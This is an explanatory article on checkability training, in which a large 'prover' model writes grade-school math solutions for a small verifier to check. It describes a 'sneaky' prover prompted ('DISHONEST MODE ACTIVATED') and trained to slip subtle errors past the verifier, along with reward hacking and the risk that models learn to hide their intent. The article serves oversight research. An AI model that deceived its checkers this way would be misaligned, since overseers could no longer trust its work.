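# Checkability training of language models with helpful and sneaky provers

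## Why a correct answer can be hard to check

Checkability training trains a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) so that a much smaller model can check its work. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024) and tried it on grade-school mathematics. The large model, the prover, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The small model, the verifier, reads the problem and the solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover has to get the answer right and write the solution so that a weaker reader can tell that the answer is right.

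A sample problem from Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, shows how one correct solution can be harder to check than another. People borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today. How many did they borrow in total? Two solutions both start from the 42 books and work out 3 × 42 = 126. One then adds 42 + 126 = 168 and answers 168, while the other goes straight to "Answer: 168". Both are correct, but the shorter one omits the addition, so the reader has to supply it.

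Kim and Lee like the shorter solution because it gets straight to the point, and readers who can add 42 and 126 at a glance may well agree. But they also trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions, and for this problem it wrote nearly the same two steps and then answered 126. If anything, 126 follows better from those steps than the right answer does. To tell which solution is right, the reader has to solve the problem themselves.

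Legibility here means how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct, which depends on the reader as well as the text. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by how accurately and quickly people judged solutions under a time limit, and they acknowledge that this is only one of many possible measures. Other researchers use the term differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists work on whether a human can follow the text, work that uses an AI judge to look for meaningless passages, and Kirchner and colleagues' work at OpenAI on whether weak verifiers can reject bad answers. The same paper points out that a text can be coherent line by line and still skip reasoning that only a strong model could fill in, as the library solution does on a very small scale.

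### Why use a small model as the checker

Kirchner and colleagues worry that models may come to outperform the people who oversee them, who will then receive work they could not have produced themselves. They give the example of a highly capable system that writes very efficient code no reviewer can read. They want models to produce something more like a court's written opinion, which gives a decision and lays out the reasons so that others can find mistakes. This relies on an assumption common in research on scalable oversight (the supervision of systems on tasks where the supervisor is the weaker party) that judging an answer is easier than producing one. That assumption is much less plausible for a badly written proof than for a well-written one.

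A model can become more accurate without becoming more legible. When OpenAI researchers rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, its solutions became harder to judge. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that human evaluators made nearly twice as many errors as a result.

Kirchner and colleagues used a small model to check solutions instead of training on human ratings of clarity, partly because of cost. Developers already use language models to help judge the outputs of other language models, and this scales further than human judging alone. Researchers can also vary a model's capability, which they can't do with a human judge. For example, they can choose a verifier with a hundredth or a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute (the computation spent on a model's initial training on text) and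 see how legibility changes with the gap. Finally, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that where human feedback on advanced systems is limited, making outputs checkable by weaker models may help people incrementally.

These are good reasons to want a small model to stand in for a human checker, but they don't show that it would do so well. A small model might miss errors that any person would catch, or mark down phrasing that no person would mind, and a prover trained to score well with it would then learn habits that don't help people. Only an experiment with human judges can settle this. Kirchner and colleagues write that they were surprised when legibility to small models seemed to carry over to humans.

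### The problems

Such an experiment requires problems with known answers and solutions that ordinary people can judge. The researchers used GSM8K, a dataset that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats (six). Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem, and they estimated that fewer than 2% contain errors serious enough to break them.

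Every problem has a single numerical answer, so a program can mark a solution by comparing its last line with the known value. In the training described here, a solution is "correct" if the two match. This standard is slightly loose because a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some do.

In 2021 the GSM8K problems were hard for language models. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated, naively by their own account, that a model trained only on the example solutions would need $10^{16}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve 80% of the test problems. The largest model they used had $1.75 \times 10^{11}$. A little over two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported results above 80% from small language models. Training on synthetic problems took a model of 1.3 billion parameters from 44.6% to 68.2%, and a separately trained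 verifier raised the result above 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called the dataset relatively easy in 2024, and it is easier still for current models. GSM8K accuracies from the 2024 experiments are therefore useful for comparing training methods on the same models, but they don't show what models can do now.

Because the problems were easy, the human judges in these experiments could have solved them themselves, given a few minutes and a pencil. The researchers gave them 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper to imitate the gap between a strong model and a weak overseer, but lacking time is not quite the same as lacking the ability to solve the problem.

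### What the written steps are for

A language model's chain of thought is the working it writes out before it answers. This working helps the model reach the answer. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model of 6 billion parameters on GSM8K, and it got 20.6% of test problems right when it wrote out the steps, against 5.2% when it gave the answer directly. The working also offers the reader a justification, but text that serves one of these purposes well may not serve the other. For example, a model might do better by solving a problem in several ways at once, in a private shorthand that a reader would have trouble following.

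Legibility also differs from explainability, the attempt to describe how a model actually reasoned. The description covers bad reasoning as well as good, and it can be arbitrarily complex. A legible solution lets the reader verify the result without needing to show how the prover arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues say that either is possible without the other, and that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high.

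If every step of a mathematical solution holds, what went on inside the model seems to matter little. But an overseer may also worry about the model's aims, and even a perfectly checkable solution is no evidence about those. Kirchner and colleagues raise a related concern, that training pressure on the chain of thought could teach a model to hide its intent. They suggest letting one model reason in any form and having a second model turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee later built a system of this kind, with a "solver" and a "translator". They prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on whether the two final answers match. The translated proof may therefore be easy to check, but readers shouldn't treat it as a transcript of how the solver reached its answer.

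### Training, rewards and what goes wrong with them

In supervised training, developers give the model examples paired with desired outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more likely. The desired output can be a worked solution or a label. A verifier, for example, is trained on many solutions labelled correct or incorrect and learns to predict the label for a new one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts without being given a desired output, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score highly more frequent.

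For arithmetic, the reward can come from a simple rule, such as one point for the right final answer. No simple rule measures clarity or helpfulness, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an output is, and use its predictions as the reward. The reward model is often trained on human comparisons between pairs of outputs. In checkability training, the verifier serves as the prover's reward model.

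Any reward model only approximates what its designers care about. Reinforcement learning raises the score, and if it runs long enough, it tends to find bad outputs that score well. Researchers call this over-optimization, reward hacking or "goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild form of this failure without any reinforcement learning. They had a model write many candidate solutions to each problem and kept the one that a verifier ranked highest. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 400, then began to fall. They thought this was because a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that fool the verifier. They also found that a small verifier ranked a larger model's output surprisingly well, and they suspected that it often relied on rather coarse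 heuristics. A prover trained to mislead a verifier can exploit such reliance on surface features.

One way to deal with an imperfect reward model is to stop optimizing against it before its scores become unreliable. Checkability training instead has a prover look for solutions that fool the verifier, then trains the next verifier on them.

### From toy games to language models

The idea of setting a prover against a verifier comes from computational complexity theory, where an interactive proof is an exchange between a powerful, untrusted prover and a trusted verifier with limited computing power. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a training method for neural networks. They wanted learning systems whose outputs could be checked by humans, or by algorithms that are better understood and need less computation.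 In their game, the verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns one whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no.

Researchers tested the game on two toy tasks. In one, called the binary erasure channel, the prover sees a single bit and sends the verifier one symbol. The prover's goal is to make the verifier conclude that the bit is 1, whatever its actual value. It cannot send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1, but it can send any other symbol in either case. The verifier learned the safe policy, which is to conclude that the bit is 1 only when it receives a "1".

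The other task, FindThePlus, is to identify the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. The verifier can inspect only part of the grid, so it relies on the prover for coordinates. If the plus has the colour the prover is arguing for, the prover sends the coordinates of the plus. Otherwise, it sends those of the most convincing patch it can find, which the trained verifier inspects and rejects.

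Anil and colleagues stress-tested each verifier by freezing it and strengthening the prover, either by training the prover further or by optimizing its messages directly. They then measured precision, the share of the verifier's "yes" verdicts that were right. Verifiers from the game scored 0.99 or 1.0 on both tasks. Verifiers trained alongside a purely cooperative prover scored zero, because they had received only honest messages and had never learned to check them.

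Both tasks had simple checking procedures known in advance, and the paper left harder problems to future work. The 2024 version came from OpenAI's Superalignment Games team, with Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yining Chen as joint lead authors. The team replaced symbols and coordinates with written solutions. It also replaced the two small networks with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of roughly a thousand in the main experiments. The prover's incentives changed too. In the 2021 game, the prover always defended the same answer, so the facts of each case decided whether it was honest or deceptive. A word problem has many possible answers, with no single one for the prover to always defend, so the OpenAI team assigned the prover a role by prompt instead.

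The prover first writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and some of them contain natural mistakes. The verifier trains on these until it can score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, helpful and sneaky. Both roles earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. Each round consists of one phase of verifier training and then one of prover training. At first the sneaky prover easily finds wrong solutions that pass. The researchers add those solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, where the same trick no longer works and the sneaky prover has to find another. They stop when the sneaky prover can no longer find a trick that works.

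## The game between prover and verifier, and what its theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues modeled the contest between prover and verifier as a formal game. They proved that, under certain assumptions, its equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the verifier accepts every helpful solution and rejects every sneaky one. Real language models violate several of these assumptions, and one of them is hard to reconcile with the idea of a weak verifier.

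### Completeness and soundness

Let $x$ be a problem and $z$ a solution, including its final answer. Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A prover $\pi$ answers problem $x$ with a solution $\pi(x)$. The verifier $v$ gives each solution a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1, which Kirchner and colleagues call the solution's convincingness.

A prover is checkable by a verifier if the pair has two properties. Completeness means that for every problem $x$,

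$$c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1,$$

so the helpful prover always gets the answer right and the verifier always gives it full marks. Soundness means that for every problem $x$ and every prover $\pi'$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0 \implies v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0,$$

so every wrong solution that a prover in the class could write scores zero.

Completeness and soundness are each easy to get without the other. A verifier that accepts everything is complete for any prover that is always right, and a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Completeness covers only the solutions that the helpful prover writes, so the verifier may reject other correct solutions, such as the library solution that skipped its last addition.

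Kirchner and colleagues take $\mathcal{H}$ to be the helpful prover's model family because they want to know whether a verifier can trust a system of a particular size and design. A verifier that is sound in this sense could still accept incorrect solutions from a larger prover.

### What each player gains

Write $h(x)$ for the prover's solution in the helpful role and $s(x)$ for its solution in the sneaky role. The verifier sees an even mixture of the two, and its utility is a negative classification loss:

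$$R_V = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[l(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[l(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x)))\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over problems, and $l$ is a loss that equals zero only when the score matches the correctness label, such as squared error, $(v-c)^2$. The label depends on the final answer, not the prover's role, so if the sneaky prover gets a problem right, the verifier minimizes its loss by accepting the solution.

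The prover's reward $r(v,q)$ depends on the score $v$ and on whether the solution is role-aligned. A role-aligned solution ($q=1$) is correct if the prover is helpful and incorrect if it is sneaky. Any other solution has $q=0$. Averaged over both roles, the prover earns

$$R_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[r(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x)))\big].$$

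The theorem allows any reward that meets two conditions:

- Every role-aligned solution earns more than every misaligned one, whatever their scores: $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,0)$ for all $v_1$ and $v_2$.
- Among role-aligned solutions, the more convincing one earns more: $r(v_1,1) > r(v_2,1)$ whenever $v_1 > v_2$.

A simple reward that meets both pays 0 for a misaligned solution and $1+v$ for an aligned one. A helpful prover then earns 1.01 for a correct solution that scores 0.01, and nothing for a wrong solution that scores 0.99. (The reward that worked best in the experiments breaks the rule that alignment always comes before convincingness.)

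The game is cooperative when the helpful prover gives a correct solution, because a higher score benefits both that prover and the verifier. It is adversarial when the sneaky prover gives an incorrect solution, since a higher score then benefits the prover but hurts the verifier.

### Why the verifier moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other (the follower) will respond as well as it can. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower can't do better against the leader's strategy, and the leader can't do better by committing to a different one, given how the follower would respond to it. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier leads by committing to a complete scoring rule, and the prover then looks for the solutions that earn the most under it.

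This order matters because it makes the verifier's loss depend on solutions that nobody has written yet. If the prover committed first, the verifier would only have to separate the helpful solution from the sneaky one on each problem, and it could give every other wrong solution the highest score without any loss. A verifier that commits first would incur a loss for those scores, since the sneaky prover would respond with whichever wrong solution scored highest.

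Anil and colleagues had already found that the order of play makes a large difference in their 2021 game, where the prover always argues for "yes". They compared eight versions, varying who commits first and when the players learn the problem. Reaching an equilibrium is the same as finding a complete and sound protocol only in the two versions where the verifier commits before anything else happens.

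The other versions fail in different ways. A prover that commits first does best by sending messages that carry no information, because honest messages would let the verifier answer "no" whenever "no" is right. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic. If both players commit at once, a complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover. If the verifier chooses its rule after the problem is given, it can adopt "always give the right answer to this problem", which involves no checking.

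A follower may also have several equally good responses, so a careful definition must specify which one the leader should expect. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) assumes the one that is worst for the leader. This choice doesn't affect Kirchner and colleagues' game if every problem has a role-aligned solution for each role. The prover's best responses are then always aligned, and aligned solutions tie only if they have the same score, so tied solutions give the verifier the same loss.

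### Theorem 1 and its proof

The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, so a prover can output any text for each problem, regardless of what it outputs for the others. The proof also assumes that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that every problem under consideration occurs with nonzero probability.

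Under these assumptions, if a verifier $v^*$ and a helpful prover $h^*$ are complete and sound, then they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover $s^*$. Conversely, the verifier and helpful prover in any such equilibrium are complete and sound. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar result for their own game, with narrower assumptions about the loss and reward.

**From checkability to equilibrium.** Suppose $v^*$ and $h^*$ are complete and sound, and let $s^*$ answer every problem with some wrong solution. By completeness, the helpful prover gets the maximum reward, $r(1,1)$, on every problem. By soundness, the sneaky prover gets $r(0,1)$. It can't do better, because every other wrong solution also scores 0, and a right solution would be misaligned, which always brings a lower reward. The verifier's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}l(1,1)+\tfrac{1}{2}l(0,0)=0$, the minimum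 possible. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

**From equilibrium to checkability.** Suppose $(v^*,h^*,s^*)$ is an equilibrium. The proof starts from the claim that the verifier's loss must be 0, then rules out each way completeness or soundness could fail.

- If the helpful prover were wrong on some problem, it could switch to a correct solution there. That solution would be role-aligned and earn more, so the prover wasn't responding as well as it could.
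- If the helpful prover were right but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would be above 0. (Kirchner and colleagues write out only the case of a score of exactly 0, but the same argument covers any score below 1.)
- If some wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover could use it. Because the verifier's loss is 0, any wrong solution that the sneaky prover currently gives must score 0, and the switch would raise its reward. If it currently gives a right solution, the switch would make it role-aligned, which also pays more.

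Each case contradicts the equilibrium assumption, so completeness and soundness must hold. This half of the proof depends heavily on its opening claim that the verifier's loss is 0.

### When the verifier can't tell the difference

Take the library problem again and suppose that it is the only problem and has only two possible solutions, a correct one that ends in 168 and an incorrect one that ends in 126. The prover has no real choice. Misaligned solutions always pay less, so it answers 168 when helpful and 126 when sneaky. With squared-error loss, the verifier loses

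$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-v_{168})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(v_{126})^2,$$

where $v_{168}$ and $v_{126}$ are the two scores.

| Verifier | Score for 168 | Score for 126 | Loss | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | fails |
| Separates them | 1 | 0 | 0 | holds | holds |
| Can't tell them apart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | fails | fails |

A verifier that can add 42 and 126 will tell the two solutions apart and have zero loss, as the theorem predicts. If the verifier is too weak to do this addition and cannot tell them apart, it must give both the same score $p$. Its loss is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}p^2$, which is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.25.

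If every available verifier is this weak, scoring both solutions 0.5 is an equilibrium. The prover is responding as well as it can, and the verifier has no better rule to commit to. Completeness fails because the correct solution doesn't score 1, and soundness fails because the incorrect one doesn't score 0.

The theorem avoids this case by letting the verifier compute any function. The verifier can then always be a perfect classifier, which scores every correct solution 1 and every incorrect solution 0, so a loss of 0 is always achievable. Kirchner and colleagues leave this step implicit, but Kim and Lee, who adapted the proof to their own version of the game, explicitly name the perfect classifier.

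This assumption fits poorly with a method built around weak verifiers. Correctness here depends only on the final answer, so a perfect classifier could solve any word problem alone by trying one number after another until one passed. It wouldn't need the written steps, and a helpful prover could satisfy it with a bare "168" or with the right number at the end of a page of nonsense. The theorem would still hold, but the solutions could be illegible to anyone else. Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition of a prover–verifier game rules out such verifiers by requiring that the verifier can't solve the problem without help. Kirchner and colleagues likewise describe their verifier as unable to produce a solution alone, even with unlimited data.

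Anil and colleagues assumed only that some available verifier is complete and sound, which is a weaker assumption than having a perfect classifier. Such a verifier must reject every wrong solution but needs to accept only one correct solution per problem. If this verifier leads, the helpful prover responds with a solution that the verifier accepts, the sneaky prover can't score above 0, and the verifier's loss is 0.

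In the library example, this could be a verifier that accepts only solutions that correctly write out 42 + 126 = 168. It would reject some correct solutions, but it would give the helpful prover an incentive to include the line. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to the complexity class NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check, even if the proofs are hard to find. Checkability training similarly needs a form of solution that the small model can check even though it couldn't have written the solution itself.

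The theorem doesn't establish whether such a form exists for a given verifier and set of problems, so this has to be tested. *Trust but Verify* (2026) used a frozen language model (one whose parameters stay fixed) as the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, its verdicts were close to chance, much like the 0.5 row of the table. The paper attributes this to missing domain knowledge, and warns that a model near the limit of its competence may both reject good arguments and accept flawed ones. This verifier was never trained on a sneaky prover's solutions, so the result doesn't show how much checkability training would have helped.

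### Other gaps between the theorem and training

The theorem's provers also differ from language models. They are deterministic, so each gives one solution per problem, whereas a language model samples its solutions and may get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The proof repeatedly changes the solution to one problem without changing the others. Training can't do this, because the same parameters produce the solutions to every problem and, in Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, are used for both the helpful and sneaky roles. Training may therefore be unable to reach a better sneaky solution even if one exists.

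Soundness can be easier to achieve in practice than in the theorem, which requires the verifier to reject every wrong text that anyone could write. In practice, the verifier only has to reject wrong texts from the provers it encounters.

A more serious problem is that both utilities are averages over problems. A verifier whose average loss is exactly 0 makes no mistakes on any problem that can come up, but a very small average loss doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the verifier is perfect on 999 problems out of 1,000 and gives full marks to a wrong solution on the remaining one. With squared error, its average loss is only 0.0005, but the sneaky prover fools it every time that problem appears.

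Hammond and Adam-Day studied what happens to the 2021 game when verifiers can make errors. They use the standard definition from complexity theory, in which a verifier accepts true claims with probability at least $1-\epsilon_c$ and rejects false ones with probability at least $1-\epsilon_s$, whatever the prover does. A protocol is valid if $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. A verifier that ignores its input and accepts with probability $p$ has error probabilities of $1-p$ and $p$, which add up to 1, so a valid protocol only has to beat blind guessing.

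Even so, they found that equilibria and valid protocols don't always correspond. In their counterexample, one "yes" case is so common that the verifier does best by accepting almost everything, to be sure of getting that case right. This strategy gives an equilibrium that isn't a valid protocol, while a valid protocol for the same problem isn't an equilibrium. The counterexample doesn't apply directly to Kirchner and colleagues' game, but a weak verifier there also has an incentive to do well on common problems at the expense of rare ones. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the correspondence by using worst-case losses in a game with several messages.

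The theorem also doesn't show how to find an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks. They say that training the players in turn can find an approximate local equilibrium. At a local equilibrium, small changes don't help either player, but a larger change still might.

Anil and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training reaches the right protocol on their one-bit toy task, but they had no such proof for larger problems. In their experiments, they looked for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, and then stress-tested the verifier. They didn't target the Stackelberg equilibrium because calculating how the follower would respond to each change by the leader takes a lot of computation. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, methods that account for the follower's response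 converge only locally and require a calculation that is intractable when the prover has many parameters. Anil and colleagues warned that using such a system before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

Nobody can confirm that a trained verifier is sound, because that would require examining every wrong solution that any prover in the class could write. Kirchner and colleagues therefore relax both completeness and soundness. For completeness, they require that the helpful prover usually be right and that the verifier accept most of its correct solutions. For soundness, they require that the verifier rarely accept wrong solutions from provers that have had limited training against it.

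The paper tests the verifier's robustness with three kinds of attack, which it describes as "far from complete", and says there is no simple way to check robustness against all sneaky provers in the family. The attacks can show that one verifier is harder to fool than another, but if an attack fails, a convincing wrong solution may still exist.

### Should a checkable prover have to be right?

Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness itself. As Kirchner and colleagues state it, a prover that gets a single problem wrong isn't checkable, no matter how clear its other solutions are. Kim and Lee find this unnatural, since a realistic model will fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. They propose to treat correctness as a separate property and to make completeness conditional:

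$$c(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \implies v(x,\pi(x)) = 1.$$

The verifier must accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, but this condition doesn't apply to wrong solutions. Soundness stays essentially the same, except that Kim and Lee apply it to every possible wrong solution, not just those from a particular class of provers.

On its own, the conditional version is too easy to satisfy. A prover that is always wrong satisfies it automatically, because it gives the verifier no correct solutions to accept. If the verifier also rejects everything, the pair is complete and sound but useless, and the original definition excludes it.

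Kim and Lee deal with this by also requiring faithfulness, which means that the translator in their system must keep the solver's final answer. This works if the solver is good. If the solver is always wrong, a faithful translator will always be wrong too, and it will still count as checkable. Kim and Lee rely on the solver's training for correctness, whereas Kirchner and colleagues include it in the definition.

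The original definition is also closer to the older idea of completeness than the objection suggests. In an interactive proof, a verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every true claim. In the appendix containing their proof, Kirchner and colleagues similarly define completeness as the existence of a prover that is right on every problem and that the verifier always accepts. This describes what the verifier can recognise, so it can still hold when a particular model misses a few problems. Kim and Lee's objection applies to the version in the main text, which makes completeness a property of one given prover.

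Kim and Lee's separation is more useful for describing an actual model. If a prover gets 60% of problems right, a reader will want to know how often the verifier accepts those correct solutions, and a definition that requires 100% accuracy can't be used to measure this. Kirchner and colleagues' relaxed version already reports the prover's pass rate separately from the verifier's recall on helpful solutions, so the two papers differ more in how they define checkability than in what they measure.

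## One round of training, step by step

Each round of checkability training first trains the verifier on saved solutions, then trains the prover against that verifier.

### Problems and known answers

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT to GSM8K so that a shortage of problems wouldn't get in the way of studying how the two models change each other. They used a method similar to the one in *TinyGSM*, which showed GPT-3.5 a GSM8K question and asked for ten similar problems, each with a Python program to compute the answer. *TinyGSM* discarded very short problems, problems without numbers and programs that wouldn't run, but didn't check whether the answers were right.

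Kirchner and colleagues say their synthetic data was validated, but they don't explain how, and they accept that some answers may be wrong. When a "known" answer is wrong, the verifier learns to prefer an incorrect solution to that problem, and the helpful prover earns reward for writing one. In a preliminary analysis, the researchers found no significant difference in test accuracy between verifiers trained on synthetic problems and those trained on real ones.

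They then split the problems at random into two equal halves, one for training the prover and one for training the verifier, because a verifier can memorize the right number for each problem it trains on. If the prover trained on the same problems, the verifier could reject its wrong solutions without reading the steps, and the prover would gain little by writing clearly.

The program that marks the final answers uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Kim and Lee's grader also uses SymPy and accepts any answer mathematically equivalent to the known one, so 0.5 matches 1/2.

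### The two models

OpenAI has disclosed that the two GPT-4-family models differ roughly a thousandfold in compute, but not their sizes. Before the first round, the team trained both models a little further (light finetuning) on mathematical text, including proofs and derivations written by people. According to OpenAI's announcement, neither model had gone through extensive post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

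The finetuning data included some GSM8K training problems, so the prover was already fairly good at such problems when checkability training began. Kirchner and colleagues think this only made it easier for the helpful prover to find correct answers. They saw qualitatively similar behaviour when they repeated the training with models that had no mathematical finetuning.

### What the verifier trains on

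In the first round, which Kirchner and colleagues number 0, all the solutions came from the base prover, the large model before any reinforcement learning. They prompted it with two solved problems followed by the new one, and it continued the pattern. The first wrong solutions shown to the verifier were this model's natural mistakes.

From the next round on, solutions from earlier rounds' helpful and sneaky provers replace some of the base prover's solutions. Later verifiers therefore train on more varied data, but the number of solutions per problem and the amount of verifier training stay the same.

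Each earlier round contributes an equal share of the verifier's training solutions. If the base prover counts as one more source, the round 3 verifier gets a quarter of its solutions from the base prover and a quarter from each of the provers of rounds 0, 1 and 2. Kim and Lee instead doubled the weight with each round. With the same four sources, their shares would be about 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%, from oldest to newest. Doubling focuses training on the newest tricks, so it protects less against forgetting older ones than equal shares do.

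Kirchner and colleagues also balance the solutions from each source so that half are correct. Otherwise, a verifier might learn that solutions in the style of round 2 are usually wrong, and score them by style. After balancing, recognizing the round no longer helps the verifier, but recognizing the prover's role may still help, since most correct solutions come from the helpful prover and most incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. The severity of this problem depends on the prover's reward.

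### The verifier's loss

Unlike the theorem's verifier, the trained one gives each solution a score $V(x,z)$ that can be any real number, and it learns by comparing two solutions to the same problem. Its loss follows the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one item beats the other. With $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\big[-\log \sigma\big((V(x,z_1)-V(x,z_2))\cdot \operatorname{sign}(c(x,z_1)-c(x,z_2))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,V(x,z)^2\Big].$$

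The sign factor is 1 if only $z_1$ is correct and $-1$ if only $z_2$ is correct. For a pair with one correct solution $z^+$ and one incorrect solution $z^-$, the first term is therefore $-\log\sigma(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-))$.

Kirchner and colleagues say that training minimizes this formula, but they print it without the minus sign before the logarithm. The omission must be a slip, because they describe the term as maximizing the likelihood that correct solutions rank above incorrect ones, which requires the minus sign. The standard loss for reward models, given in *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), also has the minus sign.

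In the library problem, suppose the verifier gives the correct solution (168) a score of 1.2 and the incorrect one (126) a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is $-1$ and the loss is about 1.31. The table leaves out the $\lambda$ term.

| Score for 168 | Score for 126 | Probability that 168 is the correct one | Corrected loss | Loss as printed |
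|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 1.31 | −1.31 |

The printed version has its lowest value in the table for the reversed pair, so minimizing it would train the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.

The slope of the corrected loss determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. It is 0.27 for the pair in the right order and 0.73 for the reversed pair, so training pushes about 2.7 times as hard on the mistake. Once the correct solution leads by 5 points, the slope is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect, so training concentrates on the pairs that the verifier still ranks wrongly. A pair with two correct or two incorrect solutions has no effect through this term, because the sign factor is 0 and the loss is 0.69 whatever the scores are.

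The pairwise term depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 have the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. With this term alone, the scores could drift by a different amount for each problem. The $\lambda$ term penalizes squared scores, which pulls them towards zero. Kirchner and colleagues don't report their value of $\lambda$. With 0.005, which Kim and Lee used for a similar penalty, the term adds less than 0.01 for scores of 1.2 and 0.2, but about 51 for scores of 101.2 and 100.2.

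Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library for training language models, describes a common open-source alternative, which penalizes the square of the two scores' sum, with a suggested coefficient of 0.01. Scores of 5 and −5 incur no penalty under that rule, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' version also discourages such a wide gap.

A verifier trained this way learns to rank solutions, but its loss sets no threshold for accepting them. In the theorem, by contrast, a score of 1 means acceptance and 0 means rejection. Kirchner and colleagues say they chose the pairwise loss for engineering convenience. In preliminary experiments, they could replace it with cross-entropy, which compares each solution's score with its own label, without changing the overall course of training.

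### How the prover gets its role

One model plays both roles, so for each training problem the procedure picks the helpful or sneaky role with equal probability and adds the matching instructions to the prompt.

The helpful prompt tells the model that it is ChatGPT and should help a user learn about a grade-school math problem. The solution must be detailed, explain every step, and maximize the user's understanding. Its last line must contain the word "Answer" and a number without units, which makes the solution easy to grade.

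The sneaky prompt contains all of this plus an extra paragraph headed "DISHONEST MODE ACTIVATED". This paragraph tells the model to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, as an additional "study aid", without pointing it out, and to keep the rest of the explanation as detailed and coherent as possible. It also warns that the model will receive negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer doesn't change, which is a fair summary of the sneaky prover's reward.

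The sneaky prover's prompt doesn't include the correct answer. To avoid that answer reliably, the prover needs some idea of what it is, so part of its task is to solve the problem. When Kim and Lee reproduced the method, they gave their sneaky prover the correct answer. This was one of two changes they made because training was otherwise too slow.

### How the prover learns

For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions. The verifier scores each solution, and the grader checks its answer. A reward function, covered in the next section, combines the score, correctness and role into one number per solution. The verifier's parameters stay fixed during this phase.

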